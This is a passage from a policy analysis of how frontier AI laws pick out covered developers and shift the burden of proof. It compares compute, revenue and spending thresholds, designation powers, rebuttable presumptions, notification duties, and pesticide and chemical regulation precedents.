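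The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three tiers nationally. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, one lawmaker was still pressing for a committee session on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

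| Law or bill | Who is covered | Who has heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with 10^23 FLOP as an indication | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, unless they rebut the presumption, and of models the Commission designates |
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
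| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Federal FRONTIER Act bill | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | **Large:** over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months. **Very large:** over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, over the same period |

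Under the federal bill, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor to check each year whether they comply with it. Licensed independent verifiers would also assess whether very large developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough.

Published summaries of these laws disagree, so a drafter should work from the statutes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes SB 53 as covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The statute also covers smaller frontier developers, which must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

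CSIS also gives January 2027 as the law's starting date, whereas Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026. Older accounts of the RAISE Act differ because the act originally defined a large developer by compute, and the 2026 amendments replaced that with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

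Small differences in wording can move a company between tiers. Consider three hypothetical companies, each of which has trained a model above 10^26:

- One has $800 million in annual revenue, mostly from other products, and has spent $400 million on AI in three years. It is a large developer in California but not under the federal bill.
- One has earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion over the same three years. It is large under the federal bill but not in California.
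- One has spent $3 billion and sold nothing. It stays in the lowest tier under both, although it may have trained the most capable model of the three.

The lowest tier may also have little force. In the RAISE Act, the clause that sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation names only large frontier developers.

### Compute as a first filter

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the main case for compute thresholds. They argued that, of the available measures, training compute best combines a rough link to capability with ease of measurement, and that officials can apply it before a model exists. Cloud companies' records can help verify the figure. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but not to determine which safeguards those models need.

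Few models exceed the compute thresholds. CSIS reported that in May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU threshold of 10^25 covered about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26. However, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* stated that no existing model had reached 10^26.

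CSIS inferred from Epoch's outside estimates that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but a model can also be missing from Epoch's list because nobody outside the company knows how much compute it used. Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three models listed. According to CSIS, its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own led the White House to consider government review of the most capable systems before release. Mythos either fell below the American threshold, which would count against compute as a measure of danger, or exceeded it without outsiders being able to tell, which would count against the claim that outsiders can easily verify compute.

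The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Later models have supported much of this argument. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1 did much better than earlier frontier models at mathematics and programming, and that the far smaller o1-mini also beat many of them at programming.

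Microsoft researchers estimate that o1-mini has about 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the figure could be wrong. By the formula above, a model of that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, eleven times as many as in the example, so o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold.

These models also perform better with more computing power at the time of use. o1 solves harder problems when it runs for longer, and a developer can run hundreds of small models together on one task. Training compute doesn't capture these gains. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, claimed in 2024 that reasoning was worth a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. That is a company researcher's estimate, but even a tenfold gain would let a model at the EU threshold match one at the American threshold.

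Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because it lets a small model acquire some of a large one's abilities without most of the original computation. An early version of the RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS attributes the tier to worries about R1, a cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Legislators later dropped the tier, and CSIS suggests they realized that developers might find other ways to make small models powerful, which a rule naming one technique would miss.

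This evidence weakens the case for treating compute as proof of safety much more than the case for using it to decide which models to examine. A model trained with 10^26 operations is still likely to be among the more capable of its time, so it is reasonable to ask its developer for a report or a test. But a model below the threshold may be just as dangerous. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this point when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold, warning that it could give the public "a false sense of security". A court or an agency should therefore not treat the fact that a model is below the threshold as evidence that its developer took enough care.

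### Triggering on measured capability

A law could instead refer to dangerous abilities directly. It might apply, for example, to any model that substantially helps a novice make a pathogen. It would then cover o1-mini if it had that ability, but not a huge model without it.

However, someone has to run the test before anyone knows whether the law applies. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that experts disagree about which test results should cause concern. They add that a trigger based on test results would discourage developers from investigating their own models, the pattern Wagner found in environmental law.

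A drafter can avoid the circularity with two triggers. The law can use compute or company size to decide who must test, then use the test results to decide who has a heavier duty, such as securing the model against theft. Developers' own safety policies already use capability thresholds to trigger heavier duties. Test results can exempt models from the heavier duty if the first trigger is too broad, but they can't identify models that the first trigger misses. In the invented example, if the law requires tests only above 10^26 FLOP, the developer that stops at 9.94 × 10^25 still avoids both duties.

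### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using the developer's size as the trigger. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. These firms change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

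Their argument covers both what the law should regulate and how it should choose its targets. Some dangers do not come from any one model's properties. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. A model with strong planning skills but no dangerous biological knowledge could become dangerous when used with a weaker model that has it. Duties attached to individual models above a compute threshold could miss all of these dangers.

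Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much of financial law instead supervises the institution, because a bank's failings can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Like financial products, frontier models can become riskier over time, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

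Supervising the company also avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one. The law could require a developer to disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities it has found, and to report separately any decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether or not the developer calls the result a new model.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, since banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and with so few frontier developers the attempt would be obvious. The wording still matters, because the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", and a literal reading might exclude a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. SB 53 avoids this problem by adding together companies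 under direct or indirect control.

The sample text counts only spending on models intended for broad reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company could dispute whether a project has that aim, which would bring back some of the argument over capability that a spending trigger was supposed to avoid.

A more serious objection is that small firms may eventually be able to build dangerous models. If the necessary knowledge spreads, a company spending $20 million, far below a $1 billion threshold, could create a biological risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need supervision and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A spending trigger therefore suits dangers that appear first at the largest companies,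 but it leaves the public exposed once small firms can afford to create them.

The American laws combine model-based and company-based triggers, since a company's size matters only after it crosses a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard a model-based trigger for company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step. But a firm that spends $10 billion on many efficient models, none trained with more than 10^26 operations, stays outside the FRONTIER Act. If meeting either condition were enough, the Act would cover that firm, and also the company that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing.

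### Designation by an authority

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This power could cover a small reasoning model or a distilled one, so developers gain less by staying just under the compute threshold.

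Designation makes officials responsible for finding evidence. Above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a developer must notify the Commission and make its own case if it wants an exemption. Below that threshold, officials have to notice the model and show that it belongs with the most advanced. They can use the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep and that the EU's AI Office can request. But providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from that duty unless their model already counts as a systemic risk. Officials may therefore have the least information about these models, whose release nobody can reverse.

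Developers cannot plan for a designation as they can for a numerical threshold. They may learn of it only after they have paid to develop the model. Officials could also use designations to favour some companies over others. Clear criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce that risk but would also slow decisions.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill's coverage.

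Governments without a designation power may still single out models by other means. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Mythos had been given a restricted release about two months earlier.

### Rules for moving the line

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Cheaper chips let more developers cross it, including some far behind the frontier, while better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the compute needed to match the model at 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP halves every year. After one year, a developer could match it with 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and fall below the American threshold. After four years, a developer would need only 6.75 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

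The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Allowing only increases would protect developers from an agency gradually extending its own reach, while letting the agency stop regulating models that have become ordinary.

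The bill also requires the official to set each threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking advances in efficiency into account. If more efficient training made models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP dangerous, following that instruction would require a lower threshold, but only Congress could lower it. An upward-only rule therefore risks leaving dangerous models uncovered, and the public exposed to them, until new legislation passes.

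The EU rule is more flexible. The European Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology requires it, and can designate individual models in the meantime. But officials may leave the threshold unchanged while more and more ordinary models cross it. Their developers must then comply with the extra duties or argue for an exemption, and the Commission must spend time on models that raise little concern.

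In California and New York, officials can recommend changes to the threshold, but only the legislature can make them. SB 53 requires recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act requires a yearly report from 2028, with any suggested updates. This keeps the decision with elected representatives, but the threshold can stay too high or too low until they agree to change it. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

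A trigger based on price can automatically stop covering a given kind of model as computing gets cheaper. The vetoed SB 1047 required a model to exceed 10^26 operations and also to cost at least $100 million in compute. If the price of computing halved, a model that once cost $100 million to train would cost $50 million, and the bill would not cover it even though it would be no safer. A price condition therefore suits a law meant to spare small companies better than one meant to find dangerous models.

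A drafter worried about both agency overreach and an outdated threshold could let officials raise the threshold permanently but lower it only for a limited time, say 12 months, unless the legislature confirms the change. If officials overreacted, the added burden on developers would be temporary. Officials could also ask for evidence about a small but dangerous model without waiting for a new statute.

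## Writing a presumption that a developer can rebut

Once a trigger has picked out a model, a rebuttable presumption is the most direct way to move the burden of persuasion to its developer. A drafter might begin with this clause: "The authority shall presume that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is dangerous, unless the developer shows otherwise." Nobody could apply it yet, because "dangerous" and "shows" have no fixed meaning, and the developer wouldn't know whether it may release the model in the meantime. A complete version has to settle seven points:

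- the fact that raises the presumption
- the conclusion the law draws from it, which might be that the model is dangerous, that it is among the most capable, or that it caused an injury
- the evidence that can rebut the conclusion, including whether safeguards or benefits count
- how convincing that evidence must be
- who decides
- when they must decide, and what happens if they don't
- which rule applies until then

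The last two look like procedural details, but in the best-documented case, American pesticide regulation, they mattered more than the rest.

### The presumption in the EU's AI Act

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 compute threshold has "high impact capabilities", which means that it at least matches the most advanced models (European Commission, *Article 51*). Article 52 sets out the procedure for rebutting this presumption. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from 2026, left both the presumption and the procedure unchanged.

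The presumption is therefore about a model's rank among other models, and only indirectly about danger. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says it expects the required level to rise as the best models improve. A developer that trained its model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations can now point to models trained with more than ten times as many. If it shows that its model is well behind the most advanced models, it has rebutted the presumption, because under the Act systemic risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities. But such a model can still be able to help a novice make a pathogen, and the public bears that risk unless the Commission designates the model separately.

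Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before the main training run. Suppose a developer decides on 1 September to train a model using 3.6 × 10^25 operations and release it the following March. It has until 15 September to report that figure and explain how it made the estimate. If it wants to contest the classification, it must present its arguments with the notification, before the model exists.

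For this reason the Commission accepts forecasts as well as results. A developer can submit expected benchmark scores based on a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from smaller models' scores. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture and size, how the developer selected and used the training data, and which tools the model will use. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 has an easier case than one at 3.6 × 10^25.

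The developer has some room to underestimate its model's capabilities in a forecast, since it runs the small experiments and chooses the benchmarks. The Commission's main protection is that the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be seriously incomplete or misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its acceptance. In the example, the developer would have to notify the Commission again if the model scored far better in February than the September forecast predicted.

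Article 52 also leaves room to argue that a model with the most advanced capabilities poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The Commission won't count safeguards as such a characteristic, so a developer cannot escape classification by showing that a filter blocks questions about pathogens. The developer can still use the filter to help meet its duties after classification. Excluding safeguards makes sense, because an exemption based on the filter would also remove the duty to keep checking that the filter works. The Commission gives no example of a characteristic that would be enough.

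The standard of proof is unclear. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that the model is an exception. In the guidelines, the Commission asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Calling a presumption into question sounds easier than demonstrating that it is false, but "manifestly" implies that the doubt must be plain. If good forecasts gave a 70 per cent chance that a model would be well behind the leaders, nobody could be sure whether that was enough until the Commission or a court decided such a case. The EU's Digital Markets Act also uses the "manifestly" wording for large online platforms, and in 2023 the Commission accepted rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, which shows that companies can meet the standard, at least in a field with good data about users.

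### Waiting for the Commission's answer

The Commission decides, and it must give reasons. Before rejecting a developer's arguments, it must send the developer a draft decision and let the developer see the file and respond. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff. That is a small team for such technical questions, though CSIS reported in May 2026 that fewer than twenty models were above the threshold.

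Meanwhile, the extra duties for models with systemic risk apply in full. They include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), which the European Commission lists as part of evaluating a model. The duties start when the model meets the threshold, and contesting the classification does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end only when it informs the developer. A developer with a good case therefore pays for duties that an earlier decision would have ended, and it never recovers that money.

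However, a developer can put its model on the market while the Commission considers the developer's rebuttal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission block a model before opening formal proceedings only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. So the developer carries the burden of showing that it doesn't owe extra safety work, but the Commission must justify stopping the model.

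A developer that fails to rebut the presumption has few options. Article 52 lets a provider with new reasons request reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model, and again six months after each refusal. That right does not cover models classified through the compute presumption, even though a model that leads the field today may be far behind in two years. Their developers can only challenge the original decision in the EU's courts or hope that the Commission raises the threshold. A drafter copying the EU's design should give them the same right to reassessment.

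As of early December 2026, no rebuttal, successful or failed, was public. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission's AI Office described a year of receiving information from providers and discussing compliance with them, but did not mention rebuttals. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not its decisions on rebuttals. No official list appears to be public, so outsiders cannot identify exempted models by checking which ones are missing from it.

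Developers may have made few attempts to rebut the presumption. Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to much of the work that a successful rebuttal would spare them. A company may also be reluctant to argue in writing that its new model is not especially capable.

Disputes may become more common now that the AI Office can impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

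### The pesticide precedent

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a similar presumption for pesticides, and the results were poor. *FIFRA and the RPAR Process*, a chapter of a 1980 National Academy of Sciences study, describes the presumption's origins. Until 1964, if officials challenged a pesticide, its maker could obtain a "protest registration" and keep selling it while the government tried to prove it ineffective or unsafe. Congress abolished that right that year. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that once a substantial question about safety arose, the manufacturer had to justify keeping the registration it needed to sell the product. A 1972 law required the agency to review some 35,000 existing products, weighing each one's risks against its benefits.

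In late 1975 the EPA adopted the "rebuttable presumption against registration". The agency had to issue the presumption if a pesticide met any of the triggers, which were acute toxicity to people, domestic animals or wildlife, chronic effects such as cancer or genetic mutations, and the lack of an antidote. The manufacturer could rebut it by showing that the EPA had misapplied the trigger, that precautions could make significant harm unlikely, or that the benefits outweighed the risks. A frontier developer could not use either of the last two arguments to escape classification under the EU's AI Act.

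The EPA planned to finish each review in about 300 days. Manufacturers had 45 days to respond and could ask for 60 more. The agency was supposed to judge the rebuttals by day 180 and propose a decision by day 240. Every step ran late. By mid-1979 the agency had started fewer than 30 reviews and finished seven, or about two a year. At that rate, reviewing the 65 active ingredients that officials considered most significant would have taken more than 30 years.

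One cause was that the agency reviewed pesticides one by one and fully studied the risks and benefits of every use. Many products shared the same ingredients, so the agency planned to study each ingredient once and apply the findings to every product containing it. An AI regulator could do something similar if a developer released several versions of one model.

In 1985 the EPA replaced the presumption with a process called Special Review. Under the new rule, *Subpart A General Provisions*, the head of the agency "may" open a review based on a validated test or other significant evidence of risk. Officials no longer had to act every time a pesticide met a trigger, so they could concentrate on the worst cases. The burden of proof stayed with whoever wanted the pesticide registered. The EPA's *Key Steps in the Special Review Process* explains that the agency could also close a case early if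 new data showed the risk was acceptable or if the manufacturer had reduced it.

This did not end the delays. Hornstein's *Regulating Pesticides* (1993), a report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found that Special Reviews took years, sometimes more than a decade. If the EPA decided to cancel a registration, the manufacturer could demand a formal hearing, and these hearings had averaged over 1,000 days. The agency could suspend a pesticide in the meantime as an "imminent hazard", but except in emergencies, that could require a hearing too. The EPA's *Special Review Process* reports that the agency has reviewed more than 100 pesticides this way since the 1970s, including those reviewed under the original presumption. The agency's *Predating Pesticide Registration Review* now lists Special Review among the programs that came before its current system, Registration Review.

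Congress had repeatedly confirmed that manufacturers bore the burden of proof. But pesticides usually stayed on sale until the process ended, so Hornstein concluded that delay let some remain on the market before anyone had settled whether their risks were reasonable. Manufacturers had little reason to hurry, because if the EPA suspended a product for missing data, the maker could get the registration back by supplying the data late, with no further penalty. Hornstein also thought the cost of hearings pushed officials to compromise on safety. Although the burden was formally on the manufacturer, the default was continued sale while the facts were unknown, so the public bore much of the risk.

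The EU has few models to classify and applies the extra duties from the start, so it is less likely to repeat this history. An American-style rule that allowed release without any duties during the review would resemble it much more closely, especially if developers could demand a full hearing.

### Presumptions in court after harm

A legislature can also use presumptions to help people who have already been harmed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after that date. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

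An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But courts must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use

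Once the defect is established, courts must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

A broader presumption covers technically complex cases. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, even with the disclosed evidence. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

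Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a patient is injured. If the patient has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court orders the developer to hand over its test records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect, so hiding bad results no longer helps the developer. A developer that never ran the tests has no records to hand over. The broader presumption can still help the patient in that case, but only if other evidence makes a defect likely. The rule therefore discourages withholding evidence more than it discourages the deliberate ignorance that Wagner described.

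Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The standard is objective, so a manufacturer's own failure to look is no excuse. But if no existing test could have revealed the defect, the injured person may receive no compensation.

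The directive's safety-requirement presumption could let claimants rely on the AI Act in court. If a developer skipped the tests required for a systemic-risk model, a claimant could argue that the developer had breached a mandatory safety requirement. However, the Commission's classification guidelines do not apply to liability law, and classifying a model as a systemic risk does not make it defective.

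The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims under national law. The claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did. This link is the hardest step to prove when a system is opaque. For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the court would have presumed the link only if it thought the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove.

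The two directives would have covered different losses. The Product Liability Directive compensates people for death, injury and damage to non-professional property or data. A company cannot claim under it if an AI agent deletes its customer database. The AI Liability Directive would have helped both companies and individuals claim for any loss that national law recognises, from businesses that use AI systems as well as those that make them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Claimants suing for fault must now rely on national rules of evidence.

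Neither directive would replace a presumption that applies before release. A person infected in a pandemic could hardly show that a particular model had probably contributed, and a presumption about defects doesn't help victims if the developer cannot pay. Legislators can also write a presumption in the developer's favor, so that a developer is presumed to have taken reasonable care if it followed an approved standard.

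### How a presumption fails

Return to the invented model with a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose the law presumes danger and holds each model for three months, long enough to repair it, unless the developer rebuts the presumption with evidence that costs $20 million. As before, a hold costs $300 million and a dangerous release costs $20 billion. The result depends on which models manage to rebut:

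| How hard rebuttal is | Dangerous models that succeed | Safe models that succeed | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 99% | $383.5 million |
| Passing the better test | 20% | 90% | $134.2 million |
| Nearly impossible | 0% | 2% | $314.1 million |

When rebuttal is routine, the presumption costs $400 million, almost as much as free release, and it gives developers of dangerous models an official clearance to show their customers. Rebuttal can become routine if developers choose their own tests, or if officials check only that a file is complete and not that it is correct.

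When rebuttal is nearly impossible, the rule costs more than the $300 million it would cost to hold every model, because developers also pay for evidence that hardly ever succeeds. If the hold lasted until the developer won instead of ending after three months, the rule would be a ban. A drafter can make rebuttal nearly impossible by accident, for example by requiring developers to prove a limit, such as 1 in 100,000, that no available test can establish.

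The success rate alone does not show whether a presumption is too easy to rebut. Under the better test, developers rebut it for 886 of every 1,000 models because most models are safe, not because the test is a rubber stamp. Under the routine version, which could fairly be called a rubber stamp, they rebut it for 988. A regulator could learn more by putting a model with a known dangerous ability through the procedure, without telling the reviewers, and seeing whether they clear it.

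Delay can make a presumption ineffective even when the standard is right. Suppose the harm from a dangerous model would build up evenly over two years, and the law allows release during the review. A decision after six months would come too late to prevent a quarter of the harm, an expected $100 million per model, and a decision after two years would prevent no harm at all. A developer that expects to lose will therefore file late and ask for extensions and hearings, as pesticide makers could.

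If the law forbids release during the review, each month of delay costs $100 million, and users bear two-thirds of that. After four months, the delay has cost as much as the expected harm from free release. Officials may still be slow, because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a late product, and rivals have a reason to raise objections.

A drafter can reduce both problems by placing the burden of a delay on whoever causes it. Hornstein wanted Congress to set a date after which the EPA would automatically suspend high-priority pesticides if important data within the manufacturer's control were still missing. A frontier AI law could likewise bar release until the developer's file is complete, then give the authority 60 days to decide. If the authority missed that deadline, the developer could offer the model to a limited number of vetted users until the authority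 decided. The missed deadline should not allow the developer to publish the model's weights, since that would be irreversible.

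## Requiring developers to notify the government

A notification duty only requires a developer to inform the authority, whereas a presumption requires it to argue its case. Notifying takes little work, but how well it protects the public depends on whether the law requires a waiting period and whether the authority can act on what it learns.

### Four kinds of notice

Under a notice-only rule, the developer that wants to release its model on 1 March sends the authority a description of the model and releases it on the planned day. The EU's two-week notice works this way, because it does not delay the release. An authority that wants to stop the model needs some other legal power and has to use it in time.

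If the law sets a 30-day waiting period, a developer that files notice on 1 March cannot release its model until 31 March. The model stays off the market during that time without anyone having to act. But the authority has no power to refuse the release, so once the period ends, the authority is in the same position as under a notice-only rule.

Where silence counts as consent, the developer may go ahead unless the authority refuses before a deadline. A drafter who chooses this design should state that the authority's silence is not a finding of safety, or developers will present it as one to customers and courts.

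Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. The model is usually in use by then, and the report can only help limit further harm.

| Design | Who must act to stop a release | Who loses if the authority is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | The authority, using some other legal power | The public |
| Notice with a waiting period | Nobody during the wait; after it, the authority, using some other legal power | The public, once the wait ends. The developer and users pay for the wait in any case |
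| Silence counts as consent | The authority, by objecting before the deadline | The public |
| Incident report | Too late for the release itself; the developer or the authority must restrict or withdraw the model | People exposed to the next incident |
| Approval first (for comparison) | Nobody, because silence means no release | The developer and users |

A waiting period that gives officials no power to act can be worse than no rule. In the running example, a month's delay costs $100 million per model. If officials only read the file, the expected harm stays at $400 million and the total rises to $500 million. The delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to prevent at least a quarter of that harm. This is plausible for hacking, because software companies can fix their products before attackers get the model, but it is hard to see what anyone could do about a pathogen in 30 days. A developer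 can avoid most of the delay by filing while it is still finishing the model, but then the authority examines a different version from the one the public will use.

### What happened with new chemicals

The United States has regulated the chemical industry under two different defaults. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to give the EPA 90 days' notice before making a new chemical. If the agency took no action, the company could start production.

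The company had to hand over the safety data it already held, but it did not have to run any tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the EPA's estimate that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. To restrict a chemical while it waited for more data, the EPA had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment would be heavily exposed to it. When a company submitted little data, officials therefore had less evidence to support such a finding.

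Critics still complain about files with too little information. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process* quotes a critic at the campaign group PEER, who says that for some assessments the EPA's scientists get a chemical's name and the abstract of one industry study. She was presumably describing the worst files, and her remark doesn't show how common they are.

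In 2016 Congress amended the law to reverse the default. According to GAO, the EPA must now make a formal determination about each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. If the EPA doesn't have enough information for a reasoned judgement, it must issue an order restricting the chemical, so missing data now count against the manufacturer.

The EPA has rarely kept to the timetable. It completed 1,163 reviews of new chemicals between 2017 and 2022, and typically met the initial 90-day limit less than 10 per cent of the time. It needed 181 days or more between 53 and 90 per cent of the time, according to National Law Review. Of the 19 manufacturers that GAO later interviewed, 16 said that delays had affected their business, according to Manufacturing Dive. The EPA blamed a shortage of staff and money. GAO blamed the lack of a standardised review process, as Borst (2025) reports in *Watchdog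 pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*. The agency has to refund the filing fee when it is late.

These figures do not prove that the EPA became slower. Under the 1976 rule, a chemical could go into production if officials had not finished reviewing it by the deadline. The 2016 rule made the same shortage of reviewers visible and shifted the burden to people who complain about it.

The same shortage would be costly for frontier models. Suppose an authority uses the better test from the running example but gets results in time for only one model in ten, and nobody can undo a release. Each test costs $20 million, even when its results come too late.

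- If silence counts as consent, nine models in ten go out before the results arrive. The expected cost is $391 million per model, of which $368 million is harm to the public.
- If silence means no release, and a late review holds the model for three months while engineers remove any danger, the expected cost is $301 million. The public's share is $8 million. Developers and users bear the other $293 million.

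Treating silence as consent costs less when the chance of danger is below 1.5 per cent, so an agency that handles mostly harmless substances could reasonably prefer the 1976 default. It would still need to identify the few notices that deserve a full review, and the EPA had little information for doing so because 85 per cent of notices lacked safety tests.

### Notice of frontier models, 2023 to 2025

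In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which created the first federal requirement for frontier developers to notify the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

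Companies had to notify the government but did not have to wait for an answer, and the order gave officials no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. The reporting requirement had lasted less than 15 months, and companies had sent their reports in confidence, so outsiders have almost no evidence of whether it worked.

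Voluntary testing continued after the order ended. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024 with a Commerce Department body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) quotes CAISI as saying that it "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research", and reports that officials had renegotiated agreements from the Biden years. Such an agreement can give the government its own test results, which a notice cannot. But it does not change the legal default, so a company that declines to sign may still release its models.

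### The June 2026 order

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 brought the White House close to a stricter rule. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, as saying that the White House was studying an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". His wording matches an affirmative safety standard, but the order Trump signed on 2 June was much milder.

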